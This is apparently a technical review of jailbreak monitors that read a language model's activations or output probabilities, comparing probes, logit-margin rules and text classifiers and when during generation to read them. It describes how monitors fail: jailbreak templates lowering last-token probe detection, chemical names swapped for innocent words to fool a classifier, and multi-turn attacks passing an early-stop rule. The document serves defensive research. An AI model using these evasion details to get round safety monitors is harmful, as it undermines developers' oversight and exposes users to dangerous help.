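# Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's internal activations: when to read them during text generation

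## How a language model writes text and where a monitor can read it

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A model may be trained to refuse requests for working malware, for example, but some phrasings still get the model to comply. Companies therefore add monitors, separate systems that check for jailbreaks and can stop the answer. A monitor can read the model's input and output text. If the company runs its own model, the monitor can also read activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input into output.

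A language model produces activations for every word of the prompt and the response, so the monitor's designer has to choose when to read them. Raising an alarm before the first word of the response keeps all harmful text from the user, but the alarm can then be based only on the prompt. Each additional word of the response provides more evidence but may also add to the harm.

### One request, step by step

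Suppose a user types "How do I descale a kettle?" into a chat assistant. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If "descale" becomes "des" and "cale", the question is eight tokens long, counting the question mark. The software then appends a few tokens of its own to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these post-instruction tokens. If there are three of them, the model receives a prompt of eleven tokens, and the last one was added by the software.

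Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of (usually) several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers; its 70-billion-parameter sibling has 80. Every layer adds two terms to the vector. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Zhao and colleagues use, the update is:

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

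Here h(t, l) is the activation, or hidden state, of token t after layer l. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time.

Attention lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how companies serve language models). In "How do I descale a kettle?", the activation at "kettle" can carry information from "How do I descale a" but not from the question mark, and it stays the same whatever comes afterwards. A monitor's reading at one token can therefore reflect only the text up to that token.

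The model processes the prompt in a pass called prefill. All eleven tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process them at once or, with long prompts, a chunk at a time, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes prefill as a single function that takes the prompt and returns the first token of the answer and a cache of intermediate results, which the model uses to generate later tokens.

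Decoding begins once the model has picked the first response token, say "Fill". The model runs "Fill" through all its layers and picks "the", then runs "the" through them and picks "kettle". Each pass yields one token. The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit (*Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025)). The activation for "Fill" doesn't exist until the model processes "Fill" to choose the next token. If the service sends out each token as soon as the model picks it, the user therefore has "Fill" before the monitor can read its activation.

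### Four points at which to read

In this example, the answer about the kettle is 120 tokens long. The table lists four points at which a monitor could read the model's activations. The third is at the 40th response token.

| Reading point | What the monitor can know | What the user has, if text streams freely | What the user has, if the service holds text back |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the prompt, say at "kettle" | The prompt up to that token | Nothing | Nothing |
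| At the last prompt token | The whole prompt, and the state from which the model picks its first word | Nothing | Nothing |
| During the response, at token 40 | The prompt and 40 tokens of the answer | About 40 tokens | Nothing, or only the chunks that have passed a check |
| After the response | The prompt and the whole answer | All 120 tokens | Nothing |

The first two rows are for prompt-stage monitors, which decide before the model writes anything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe one at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. It combines activations from all the prompt's tokens into one score, and a high score triggers a countermeasure in place of the normal answer. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines a design that reads only the final prompt token. If that reading misses the attack, the refusal mechanism is not triggered and the model answers.

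"During the prompt" refers more to a position in the text than to a moment in time. When the hardware processes a short prompt in one pass, the activations at "kettle" and at the last token become available almost together, so the builder saves almost nothing by stopping at "kettle". Reading there makes sense if a telltale passage sits in the middle of the prompt. Stopping early saves significant time only with long prompts that the hardware processes in chunks.

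A streaming monitor covers the third row. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built one at Anthropic that checks the prompt and then keeps checking while the model writes; a single flag blocks the rest of the response. The defence in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) runs its check at a random 20% of decoding steps and returns a fixed refusal if any check fails. This worked substantially better than applying the same check only to the complete response. The result comes from one method with its own kind of score, but it is a reason not to assume that the reading taken after the most text is the most accurate.

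How much text has reached the user depends on the delivery rule as well as the monitor. The examples here come from product documentation for filters that read text, but the same options apply to a monitor that reads activations. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's guardrails software by default finishes all its checks before it shows any output. In streaming mode, it shows text while the checks run, so a violation may appear briefly before a check triggers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an option between these two, in which Amazon's Bedrock service buffers a chunk of text and scans it before passing it on. The default chunk in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, or eight to ten English words.

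Holding text back makes the user wait and reduces the benefit of an early alarm. If the service withholds the whole answer until the end, an alarm at token 40 prevents no more harm than one at token 120, though it saves the computation for the 80 tokens in between. If the service streams text freely, the earlier alarm also keeps the user from reading those 80 tokens.

### Two meanings of "early"

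Researchers use "early" both for a token near the start of the text and for a layer near the bottom of the stack. A reading can be early in one sense and late in the other. For example, a reading from the last layer at the last prompt token is late in the stack, but it happens before the user receives any of the response. A reading from the third layer at response token 100 is early in the stack but late in the text.

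Waiting for a later layer delays a monitor much less than waiting for a later token. Going from layer 16 to layer 32 takes part of a single forward pass, and the model outputs no text in the meantime. Going from the last prompt token to response token 40 takes 40 passes, and about 40 tokens reach the user by then if the system streams them without holding any back.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested how both token position and layer depth affect prediction. They had Llama-3.1-8B reason in writing before it answered multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict its eventual answer from activations on the question alone. On one dataset, predictions from the first quarter of the question were barely better than guessing, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Early layers consistently predicted poorly, while whether middle or late layers did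 better depended on the dataset. A monitor can therefore read too early in the text or at too early a layer, but moving to a deeper layer takes much less computation than waiting for later tokens.

### Attempt, success and harmful content

"Detecting a jailbreak" can mean spotting an attempted attack, an attack that will succeed, or harmful content in the response. When a monitor can do this depends on which of the three its builder wants it to spot.

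Whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt depends on the prompt alone, so a monitor can judge this as soon as the prompt is complete. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) try to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using a single pass over the prompt. They explicitly exclude the question of whether the model would comply.

Success is another matter, because the prompt does not settle it. A model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, and the probability of a whole response Y given a prompt X is a product over its T tokens:

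P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(y_T | X, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The prompt determines these probabilities, but not which response the model will sample. If a model would comply with an attack in three out of ten samples, a monitor that reads only the prompt can at best estimate a 30% chance that the attack will succeed.

Such forecasts can beat guessing. Ashok and May instructed their model to refuse malicious requests, then trained classifiers on prompt activations to predict whether it would refuse, letting them abstain when confidence was low. The classifiers made a prediction for 83% of the prompts and matched the model's behaviour in over 90% of those cases. But the data mixed malicious and benign prompts, so a classifier could do well by telling the two apart, even if it couldn't predict which attacks would succeed. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and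 colleagues, 2024) used only jailbreak attempts and predicted their success with over 80% accuracy on three of five models, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy mostly did not carry over to types of attack absent from training.

Harmful content can be observed only once the model has written it, which may be several harmless sentences into an answer. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) call the first token of a failure its onset. They distinguish a warning before the onset from detection during the failure and from a verdict on the finished response. Before the onset, a monitor is still predicting whether a failure will occur, but it can use the part of the answer already written. After the onset, the text contains evidence of the failure, but a monitor may need to read the prompt as well as the response to recognize it. Cunningham and colleagues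 found that attackers could get a model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

The choice of target also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a user tries a known jailbreak, the monitor raises an alarm, and the model would have refused anyway. The alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to catch attempts, but it is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch only harmful answers.

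### What a probe computes

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on them. In its basic form it is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector h is the activation at the chosen token and layer. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training finds values of w and b that push the score towards 1 on examples labelled as positive and towards 0 on the rest. The probe therefore learns to detect jailbreak attempts, successful jailbreaks or harmful responses, depending on which of these the positive label marks.

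A simplified example uses activations with two numbers instead of thousands, and a trained probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The question about the kettle gives h = (0.5, 1.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.18. A jailbreak prompt gives h = (2, 0.5), a sum of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the second prompt. On a graph with the two numbers as axes, this threshold is the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, with flagged prompts on one side. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shifts the line to about 2h₁ − h₂ = 3.2 without changing its slope. The jailbreak prompt, for which 2h₁ − h₂ = 3.5, is still narrowly on the flagged side.

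Kramár and colleagues point out that the probe itself is the only extra computation, because the model already has to compute h to write its answer. The simplest probe in the Google DeepMind study averages the weighted sums over all the tokens of the prompt, while Cunningham and colleagues compute a score at every token and concatenate the activations of all the layers to form h.

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Take 10,020 conversations, of which 20 are attacks. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 18 of the attacks but also flags 100 harmless conversations, so about 85% of its alarms are false. The false positive rate also depends on whether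 each case is a token or a whole conversation, because a streaming monitor that reads 120 tokens has 120 chances to raise a false alarm in one conversation.

Neither number measures when the alarm came. De Negri and colleagues give an example from a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has reached the limit has close to perfect recall for these loops, but it fires too late to stop any of them. A streaming monitor's recall should therefore be reported with its detection delay, which is the number of response tokens the model has written before the alarm.

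## Choosing what to read: text, output probabilities or internal states

A probe needs activations, which most companies that build products on a language model can't access. A monitor's design therefore depends on what data its builder can get. A black-box monitor reads only text. A grey-box monitor also reads output probabilities, which are the model's probabilities for each possible next token. A white-box monitor can read activations as well.

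Someone who pays to use a closed model, such as a shop with a help desk built on Claude or Gemini, gets text. Some services also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. The company that runs the model can read the text, all the output probabilities and the internal states. So can anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) on their own hardware. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company usually gets only text.

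### What each monitor receives

The table returns to the question about the kettle and its 120-token answer.

| Reading point | Black-box monitor | A grey-box monitor also gets | A white-box monitor also gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the prompt, at "kettle" | The prompt up to "kettle" | The probabilities for the token after "kettle" | The activations at "kettle" and at every earlier token |
| At the last prompt token | The whole prompt | The probabilities for the first response token | The activations at all eleven prompt tokens |
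| During the response, at token 40 | The prompt and 40 tokens of the answer | The probabilities from which the model picked each of the 40 tokens | The activations at the prompt tokens and the 40 response tokens |
| After the response | The prompt and the whole answer | The probabilities behind all 120 tokens | The activations at every token |

At the last prompt token, a black-box monitor has only the text of the request, which doesn't show how the model will respond. A grey-box monitor can also compare the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Fill" as the next token, and a white-box monitor can read the activations from which the model computes those probabilities. By token 40 of the response, the text usually shows whether the model has refused, so access to probabilities or activations should help less in predicting refusal.

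A model computes its activations from the text, so they add no new facts about the conversation, and anyone with the same weights can recompute them by running the model again on a transcript. White-box access avoids that second run and shows how this particular model is processing the text. A customer of a closed model can still feed the conversation to a separate open model and train a probe on the open model's activations. This counts as a black-box monitor because it takes only text from the protected model.

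Security papers often use the same three words for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the weights of the system under attack, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the results. The attacker's label can differ from the monitor's. For example, if a company keeps its model and probe private, the monitor is white-box but attackers have only black-box access. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that activation monitors are more robust than text classifiers "across all levels of access", which most likely refers to the attacker's access. This report always uses the words to describe the monitor.

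### Tracking refusal in the output probabilities

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box method called Temporal Logit Observability, which needs no training. It tracks, token by token, whether a model is tending towards refusing or complying. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities, and a higher logit means the token is more probable.

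The method uses two short lists of English words and phrases. The refusal list has 26 entries, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". The compliance list has 21, including "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". At each step, the software looks up the logits of the tokens on each list, averages the ten highest and takes the difference:

S(t) = mean of the ten highest compliance logits − mean of the ten highest refusal logits

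If the two means are 8 and 11, the margin S(t) is −3 and the refusal mean is higher. The subtraction matters because the two means rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of 0.979, so either mean alone mostly reflects how large the logits are at that point in the text.

S(t) comes from the logits that the model uses to pick response token t, so it is available just before the model generates that token. Park and colleagues also record S(0) at the last prompt token, which is practically the same as S(1).

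The early-stop rule uses the margins S(1) to S(5). If any of the five is negative, the response continues. Otherwise the software stops it and substitutes a standard refusal. For example, a response with margins of 4, 2 and −1 would continue, while one with margins of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 would stop. If the service streams each token as the model picks it, the user has already received four tokens when the response stops.

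A model that refuses a harmful request usually starts to show signs of refusal within a few tokens. If none have appeared by the fifth token, the attack is probably working, which is the reason to stop the response.

Park and colleagues tested the rule on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. On each model, they tried 60 harmful requests with each of three types of attack, for a total of 720 attacks. They used a classifier called Llama Guard to determine which attacks had succeeded. Its labels matched those of human raters on 102 of 132 clear cases, in an audit that deliberately included many hard ones. The rule cut the overall share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied widely between types of attack. The table shows the results pooled over the four models.

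| Type of attack | Success without the rule | Success with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request wrapped in a fictional scenario | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Request with a machine-optimized suffix | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Request after several turns of conversation | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| All attacks | 39.6% | 13.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker builds up to a request gradually. In each, the margin must have dipped below zero within five tokens, and the model complied anyway. Park and colleagues present the rule as a test of whether the signal is useful, not as a complete defence.

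False alarms also varied with the format of the prompt. The rule stopped 0.0% of responses to plain harmless questions but 46.0% of responses to harmless questions formatted like attacks. A stricter version stops a response only if S(0) is also below 6.3. This lowered false alarms on the attack-formatted questions to 12.6%, but it reduced attack success by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original rule. On Mistral, the extra condition barely helped, and the rule still stopped 44.4% of responses to these questions.

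The 0.0% false positive rate is odd, because the rule stops responses that don't lean towards refusal, and a normal answer about a kettle wouldn't be expected to. A likely explanation is that the margin often falls below zero for reasons unrelated to refusal. Park and colleagues say that its sign on harmless prompts depends on the prompt's format rather than on safety. On three of the four models, the average margin was negative even for harmless requests in the suffix format. If this explanation is right, a different chat format or system prompt could change the false positive rate considerably, and builders would have to measure it again on their own traffic.

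### How much the extra access adds

In a rough comparison on the same 720 attacks, the margin separated successful attacks from failed ones better when averaged over the first five tokens of the response (AUC 0.771) than when read before the first token (0.680). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over the whole response gave 0.758. A simple keyword check for refusals reached 0.748, so even the best of these margins was only slightly better than a crude reading of the text.

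Most of the gain from waiting five tokens disappears when the AUC is calculated separately for each model and type of attack. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and attack, it was 0.705 before the first token, 0.717 over the first five and 0.750 over the whole response. The pooled figures mix attacks that usually work with attacks that rarely do, so a score can do well partly by distinguishing those two groups. The separate figures are therefore more relevant to a builder who expects one main type of attack, though some are based on few cases: three combinations had five or fewer successful attacks.

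Park and colleagues also compared the word lists with two ways of reading activations. The first subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts, then measures how far later activations lie along the resulting "refusal direction". This method uses no information about which attacks succeeded. The second is a trained logistic regression, the same kind of probe as in the kettle example. The table gives the AUC of each over the first five response tokens.

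| Model | Word lists (grey-box) | Refusal direction (white-box) | Trained probe (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.855 |
| Qwen | 0.574 | 0.588 | 0.730 |
| Mistral | 0.634 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Gemma | 0.683 | 0.793 | 0.829 |
| Average | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.803 |

The word lists do at least as well as the activations on Llama, but barely better than guessing on Qwen. On Qwen, the margin moves the wrong way relative to the refusal direction for two of the three types of attack, while on the other three models it moves as expected for all three. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fixed word list and find that lists made for a specific model recover more of the signal.

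But Qwen's refusal direction does almost as badly as the word lists, even though it uses activations. Only the trained probe does clearly better, so training seems to have mattered more here than access to activations. The probe may also do better partly because it recognizes the type of attack, since the three types succeeded at quite different rates on Qwen.

This kind of grey-box access is also rarer than it sounds. The method needs the logits of every word on its lists, but a closed model's service may return only the 20 most likely tokens. When Park and colleagues simulated that limit on Llama, only 2–3% of the refusal tokens were still visible, and the sign of the margin was correct just 52–58% of the time, little better than chance. Most people who can get all the logits are running the model themselves, so they could also read its activations. For them, the advantage of using word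 lists is not needing labelled examples.

### A probe against two text classifiers

For a company that runs its own model, the main choice is between a probe and a separate text classifier, a second language model trained to judge conversations. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and in keeping false positives low, and reported that the two made uncorrelated errors. Cunningham and colleagues later made a similar comparison on a production model.

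The probe read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized Anthropic model. It was compared with two text classifiers. Anthropic had fine-tuned the small one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the extra-small one from an internal model about a third of the size. All three could read the prompt along with the response, so the text classifiers weren't at a disadvantage when answers were written in code words. The probe's loss function was designed for judging unfinished responses.

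The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. A monitor stopped an attack if it raised an alarm at any point while the model was writing. Cunningham and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection. Otherwise, a monitor could have looked better simply by raising more alarms.

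At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The small text classifier did slightly better and the extra-small one did worse. The probe, a simple weighted sum, therefore came close to matching a separate language model that had to read the whole exchange. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, reports that Google DeepMind's probes also matched or outperformed a text classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions.

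The probe raised more alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests. This is consistent with their equal refusal rates on WildChat, because general conversations contain relatively few questions about topics like reaction conditions or bacterial cultures. A probe that flags one in a thousand ordinary conversations could flag a much larger share of a chemist's. Anyone who builds a monitor for a scientific product should set its threshold using scientific traffic as well as general chat.

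The comparison doesn't show why the probe did so well. Unlike the text classifiers, it read activations and drew on Sonnet, a more capable model line than Haiku, so either difference could explain the result. Including a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would have helped separate the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues made one but used it only to label the probe's training data. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the monitor being tested.

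### Why different mistakes are useful

Cunningham and colleagues then compared how the monitors ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two monitors produce the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small text classifier than between the two text classifiers.

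The benefit of such differences is easiest to see with a made-up case. Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of attacks, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, m is 0.1. If their misses are perfectly correlated (r = 1), the same 100 attacks get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. With r = 0.5, 55 attacks get past both. With uncorrelated misses (r = 0), 10 do.

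These figures assume that either monitor can stop a response on its own, so their false alarms also add up. Two monitors that each refuse 0.1% of harmless conversations could together refuse almost 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by taking a weighted average of the two raw scores (the values before the sigmoid) and setting a new threshold that brought refusals back to 0.1%. If the threshold is 1 and an attack scores 4 on the probe and −1 on the text classifier, the text classifier alone would miss it, but an equal-weighted average of 1.5 would catch it. Averaging would still miss an attack that scores −1 on both.

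Combining the probe with the small text classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement, even though it took more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it should. But equal weights were already close to the best for the probe and the small classifier, so this probably had little effect on their combined result.

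The low correlation between the two monitors is useful because both were also accurate. A monitor that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero with everything. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that the probe and the text classifier each detect things the other misses. It also says that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. Testing this second claim requires attacks aimed at the probe itself, which a fixed set of old jailbreaks doesn't include.

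### Moving a monitor to a new model

A probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from. Another model's activations may have a different length, so the probe's weights wouldn't fit them. Even if the length is the same, the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in another. Further training of the same model can also shift its activations enough that the probe's weights no longer work. Cunningham and colleagues used Sonnet 4's activations in their experiments, but the probe they tested on live traffic read the activations of Sonnet 4.5, the model it protected.

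Refitting a probe takes little compute compared with training a language model. The builder can keep the labelled conversations and run them through the new model to get new activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that recomputing the activations during each training run was faster than saving and loading them, because there was so much data to move. They could also train several versions of a probe at once on the same activations. The larger burden may be organizational, since each update to the model requires a new probe, threshold and round of tests before release.

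A text classifier can be used with different models because text has the same form whichever model wrote it. The two classifiers compared with the Sonnet 4 probe, for example, had earlier protected Claude Opus 4. Builders should still check the threshold when they switch models, because the new model may write longer answers or be better at following an attacker's encoding instructions.

A text classifier needs its own forward pass over every token it judges, which takes several orders of magnitude more compute than a probe's weighted sum. However, the classifier can run on separate hardware or at another company. A probe needs access to activations from the software that runs the protected model, so a customer who receives only text cannot use one on that model.

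## Checking at the end of the prompt: which position and which layers

A company that can read its model's activations can check a whole request with a single probe reading at the last prompt token, after the model has read the full prompt and before the user receives any of the answer. This check is easy to set up and takes little compute. The last token has one activation per layer, and the activation's length is the same however long the prompt is. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so a basic probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per prompt. Each training prompt needs only one label, because nobody has to decide which of its tokens are harmful. Attention can carry information about a harmful request from the middle of the prompt to the last token, but that token's activation may not clearly represent every harmful passage.

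### Plain requests and disguised ones

*Before the Last Token* tests probes on jailbreaks after training them only on plain harmful requests and benign prompts. The probes use a design called SafeSwitch, which compresses the last token's activation to 64 numbers and then classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. The study covers Llama, Mistral and OLMo3, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each.

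The main test used harmful requests from SorryBench, none of which were in the probes' training data. It presented them first unchanged, then inside jailbreak templates, which add material such as role play or special instructions. A third set, XSTest, contains harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The table shows the share of each set that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

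| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same requests in jailbreak templates | Harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% |
| Mistral | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3 | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% |

Because the underlying requests were the same, the drop from the first column to the second must come from the templates. The probes caught at least 96.2% of plain requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests alone did not cause such a drop. Out of 900 jailbreak prompts, the probes missed 250 on Llama, 118 on Mistral and 328 on OLMo3.

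A lower threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but also flag more of the XSTest questions. Those questions are deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower than 23–36%. Still, there is little room to lower the threshold when the probe already flags a third of harmless look-alikes.

One possible explanation is that 64 numbers are too few to hold the relevant information. The study tested this by training wider probes, with up to 1,024 numbers. On Llama, detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0%. On Mistral, it fluctuated as width increased and ended at 87.6%, barely above where it started. On OLMo3, it fell from 63.6% to 55.7%. A wider probe can read more directions in the activations, but it can't learn which of them reveal a disguised request from training on plain prompts alone.

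A geometric analysis supports this explanation. It takes the direction from the average benign training prompt to the average missed jailbreak, and measures how much of that direction's squared length lies within the part of the activation that the 64-number probe can read. The share was 3.5% on Llama, 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo3. For comparison, 64 random directions out of Llama's 4,096 would capture about 1.6%. The share was higher for the direction from benign to plain harmful prompts, at 9.0% to 12.6%. The missed jailbreaks therefore differ from benign prompts mainly in ways that barely affect the probe's score. Within the part that the probe reads, caught jailbreaks differ from missed ones in much the same way that plain harmful requests differ from benign prompts, so the probe catches a jailbreak when its final activation still resembles that of a plain harmful request.

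### Looking back through the prompt

The next experiment ran the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks. An automatic search found the original request's exact wording inside the template for 87 of the 250 misses on Llama, 65 of the 118 on Mistral and 127 of the 328 on OLMo3. In all of these cases, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request but was below it again at the last token. On Llama, the average peak within the request was 0.998 and the average final score was 0.174. Scores did not fade like this in a control with 100 plain harmful requests per model, where average final scores were 0.889 or higher.

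Scoring every token and taking the maximum does not fix this. On all three models, that rule flagged 100% of the jailbreaks but also 100% of the XSTest questions. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so they were never trained to give low scores at the other tokens of a harmless prompt.

The failure of this rule also weakens the evidence that the probes had recognized the harmful request. On Llama, the harmless XSTest questions had an average peak of 0.998 and an average final score of 0.229, almost the same as the missed jailbreaks. A high score on the request's tokens may therefore mean only that the probe gives high scores in the middle of many prompts. Running the probe on harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would help show which explanation is right.

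Averaging over the prompt can fail in a similar way. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares using the last token's activation with using the average activation of all tokens. Its detector finds the training prompts with the most similar activations and checks how many of them are malicious. On text prompts, averaging reduced the share of missed attacks from 23.2% to 12.3% on a small Gemma model and from 34.3% to 13.6% on a small Phi model. But it raised the false positive rate from 6.0% to 85.7% on Gemma and from 0.5% to 83.0% on Phi, which would make the detector useless in practice.

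These results don't rule out reading several tokens. The simplest probe in the Google DeepMind study, for example, averages its scores over the whole prompt, but its weights were trained for averaging. A monitor has to combine tokens the same way it did in training, and it is harder to choose how to combine them when prompts are long.

### Modelling the path of the activations

*Before the Last Token* also tries a method that uses the order of the tokens. It classifies a prompt by whether the whole sequence of activations looks more like that of a harmful prompt or a benign one, rather than by a single high probe score. Like the original probes, it is trained only on plain prompts.

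The method first compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to the harmful training prompts and one to the benign ones. A hidden Markov model represents a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states, here two. Each state has a typical activation and a spread around it, and the fitting also estimates how likely the sequence is to switch from one state to the other.

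For a new prompt, the method calculates how well each of the two models fits the user's part of the text. If that part has T tokens with compressed activations z₁ to z_T, the score is:

s = (1 / T) × [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, with a log-likelihood of −1,800 under the harmful model and −1,830 under the benign one. The difference of 30, divided by the 20 tokens, gives a score of 1.5, which means the harmful model fits better. Dividing by the token count T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because of their length. The study set the alarm threshold on the plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks or XSTest questions.

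| Model | Jailbreaks flagged | Misses of the last-token probe recovered | XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3 | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

The method caught more jailbreaks than the last-token probe on every model and raised less than half as many false alarms on XSTest. It can still classify the prompt before the model generates the first response token.

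The results probably make the method look better than it would be on real traffic. The jailbreaks were requests inside elaborate templates, while the XSTest questions were plain. A method that only reacted to long or unusual prompts could do well on this comparison and then flag harmless role play. Within each set of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, so the score is unlikely to be just a measure of length, but these correlations don't show how much of the gap between the two sets comes from length. The study describes the method as a diagnostic complement to last-token probes rather than a deployed detector, and leaves tests on jailbreaks of controlled length and on attacks adapted to the method to future work.

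### Predicting which attacks will succeed

A last-token probe can also be trained to predict whether an attack will work. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and used an automated grader to label which ones produced harmful answers. Their main probes used the last prompt token's activation, averaged over all layers. Accuracy exceeded 80% only for the two Llama models and Mistral, and was at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen.

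Half the examples in these tests were successful attacks, a far higher share than a monitor would normally receive. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack method succeeded only 4% of the time. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and a probe correctly classifies 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It would flag 32 attempts that would succeed and 192 that would fail, so about one in seven flagged attempts would succeed.

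The attack methods' success rates also varied widely. On Mistral, the best method succeeded over 90% of the time, compared with a median of 26%. A probe could therefore get many predictions right just by detecting which method was used.

To test whether the predictions carried over to new attacks, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can, had the same problem. Only Mistral's probes were consistently more accurate on unseen attacks, but Mistral was also the only model without safety fine-tuning.

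A builder might use such predictions to ignore attacks that the model would refuse anyway. This would be risky with a new type of attack, because predictions worse than guessing could suppress alerts for the attacks that would succeed.

### Do jailbreaks look harmful in early layers?

Anyone building a detector that reads the last token also has to choose a layer. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) make an influential argument for early layers in *EEG-Defender*. They plotted activations from benign prompts, plain harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks in 32-layer models. Around layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmful prompts. By layer 12 they had moved slightly towards the benign ones, and by layers 28 and 32 they had moved much further.

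This may be because early layers mostly reflect what the prompt is about, while late layers prepare the answer. A successful jailbreak has the same subject as a harmful request, but the model is likely to begin its answer as it would for a benign one ("Sure, here is"). A late-layer probe trained only on plain prompts may therefore partly detect whether the model is about to refuse, which is of little use when the jailbreak has prevented the refusal.

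To test the idea quantitatively, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer on benign prompts and on harmful prompts that the model refused, then tested them on harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Accuracy exceeded 80% up to layer 12 on both Llama 2 and Vicuna, and was much lower in later layers. This figure appears to measure only recall, not how many harmless prompts the early-layer classifiers would have flagged.

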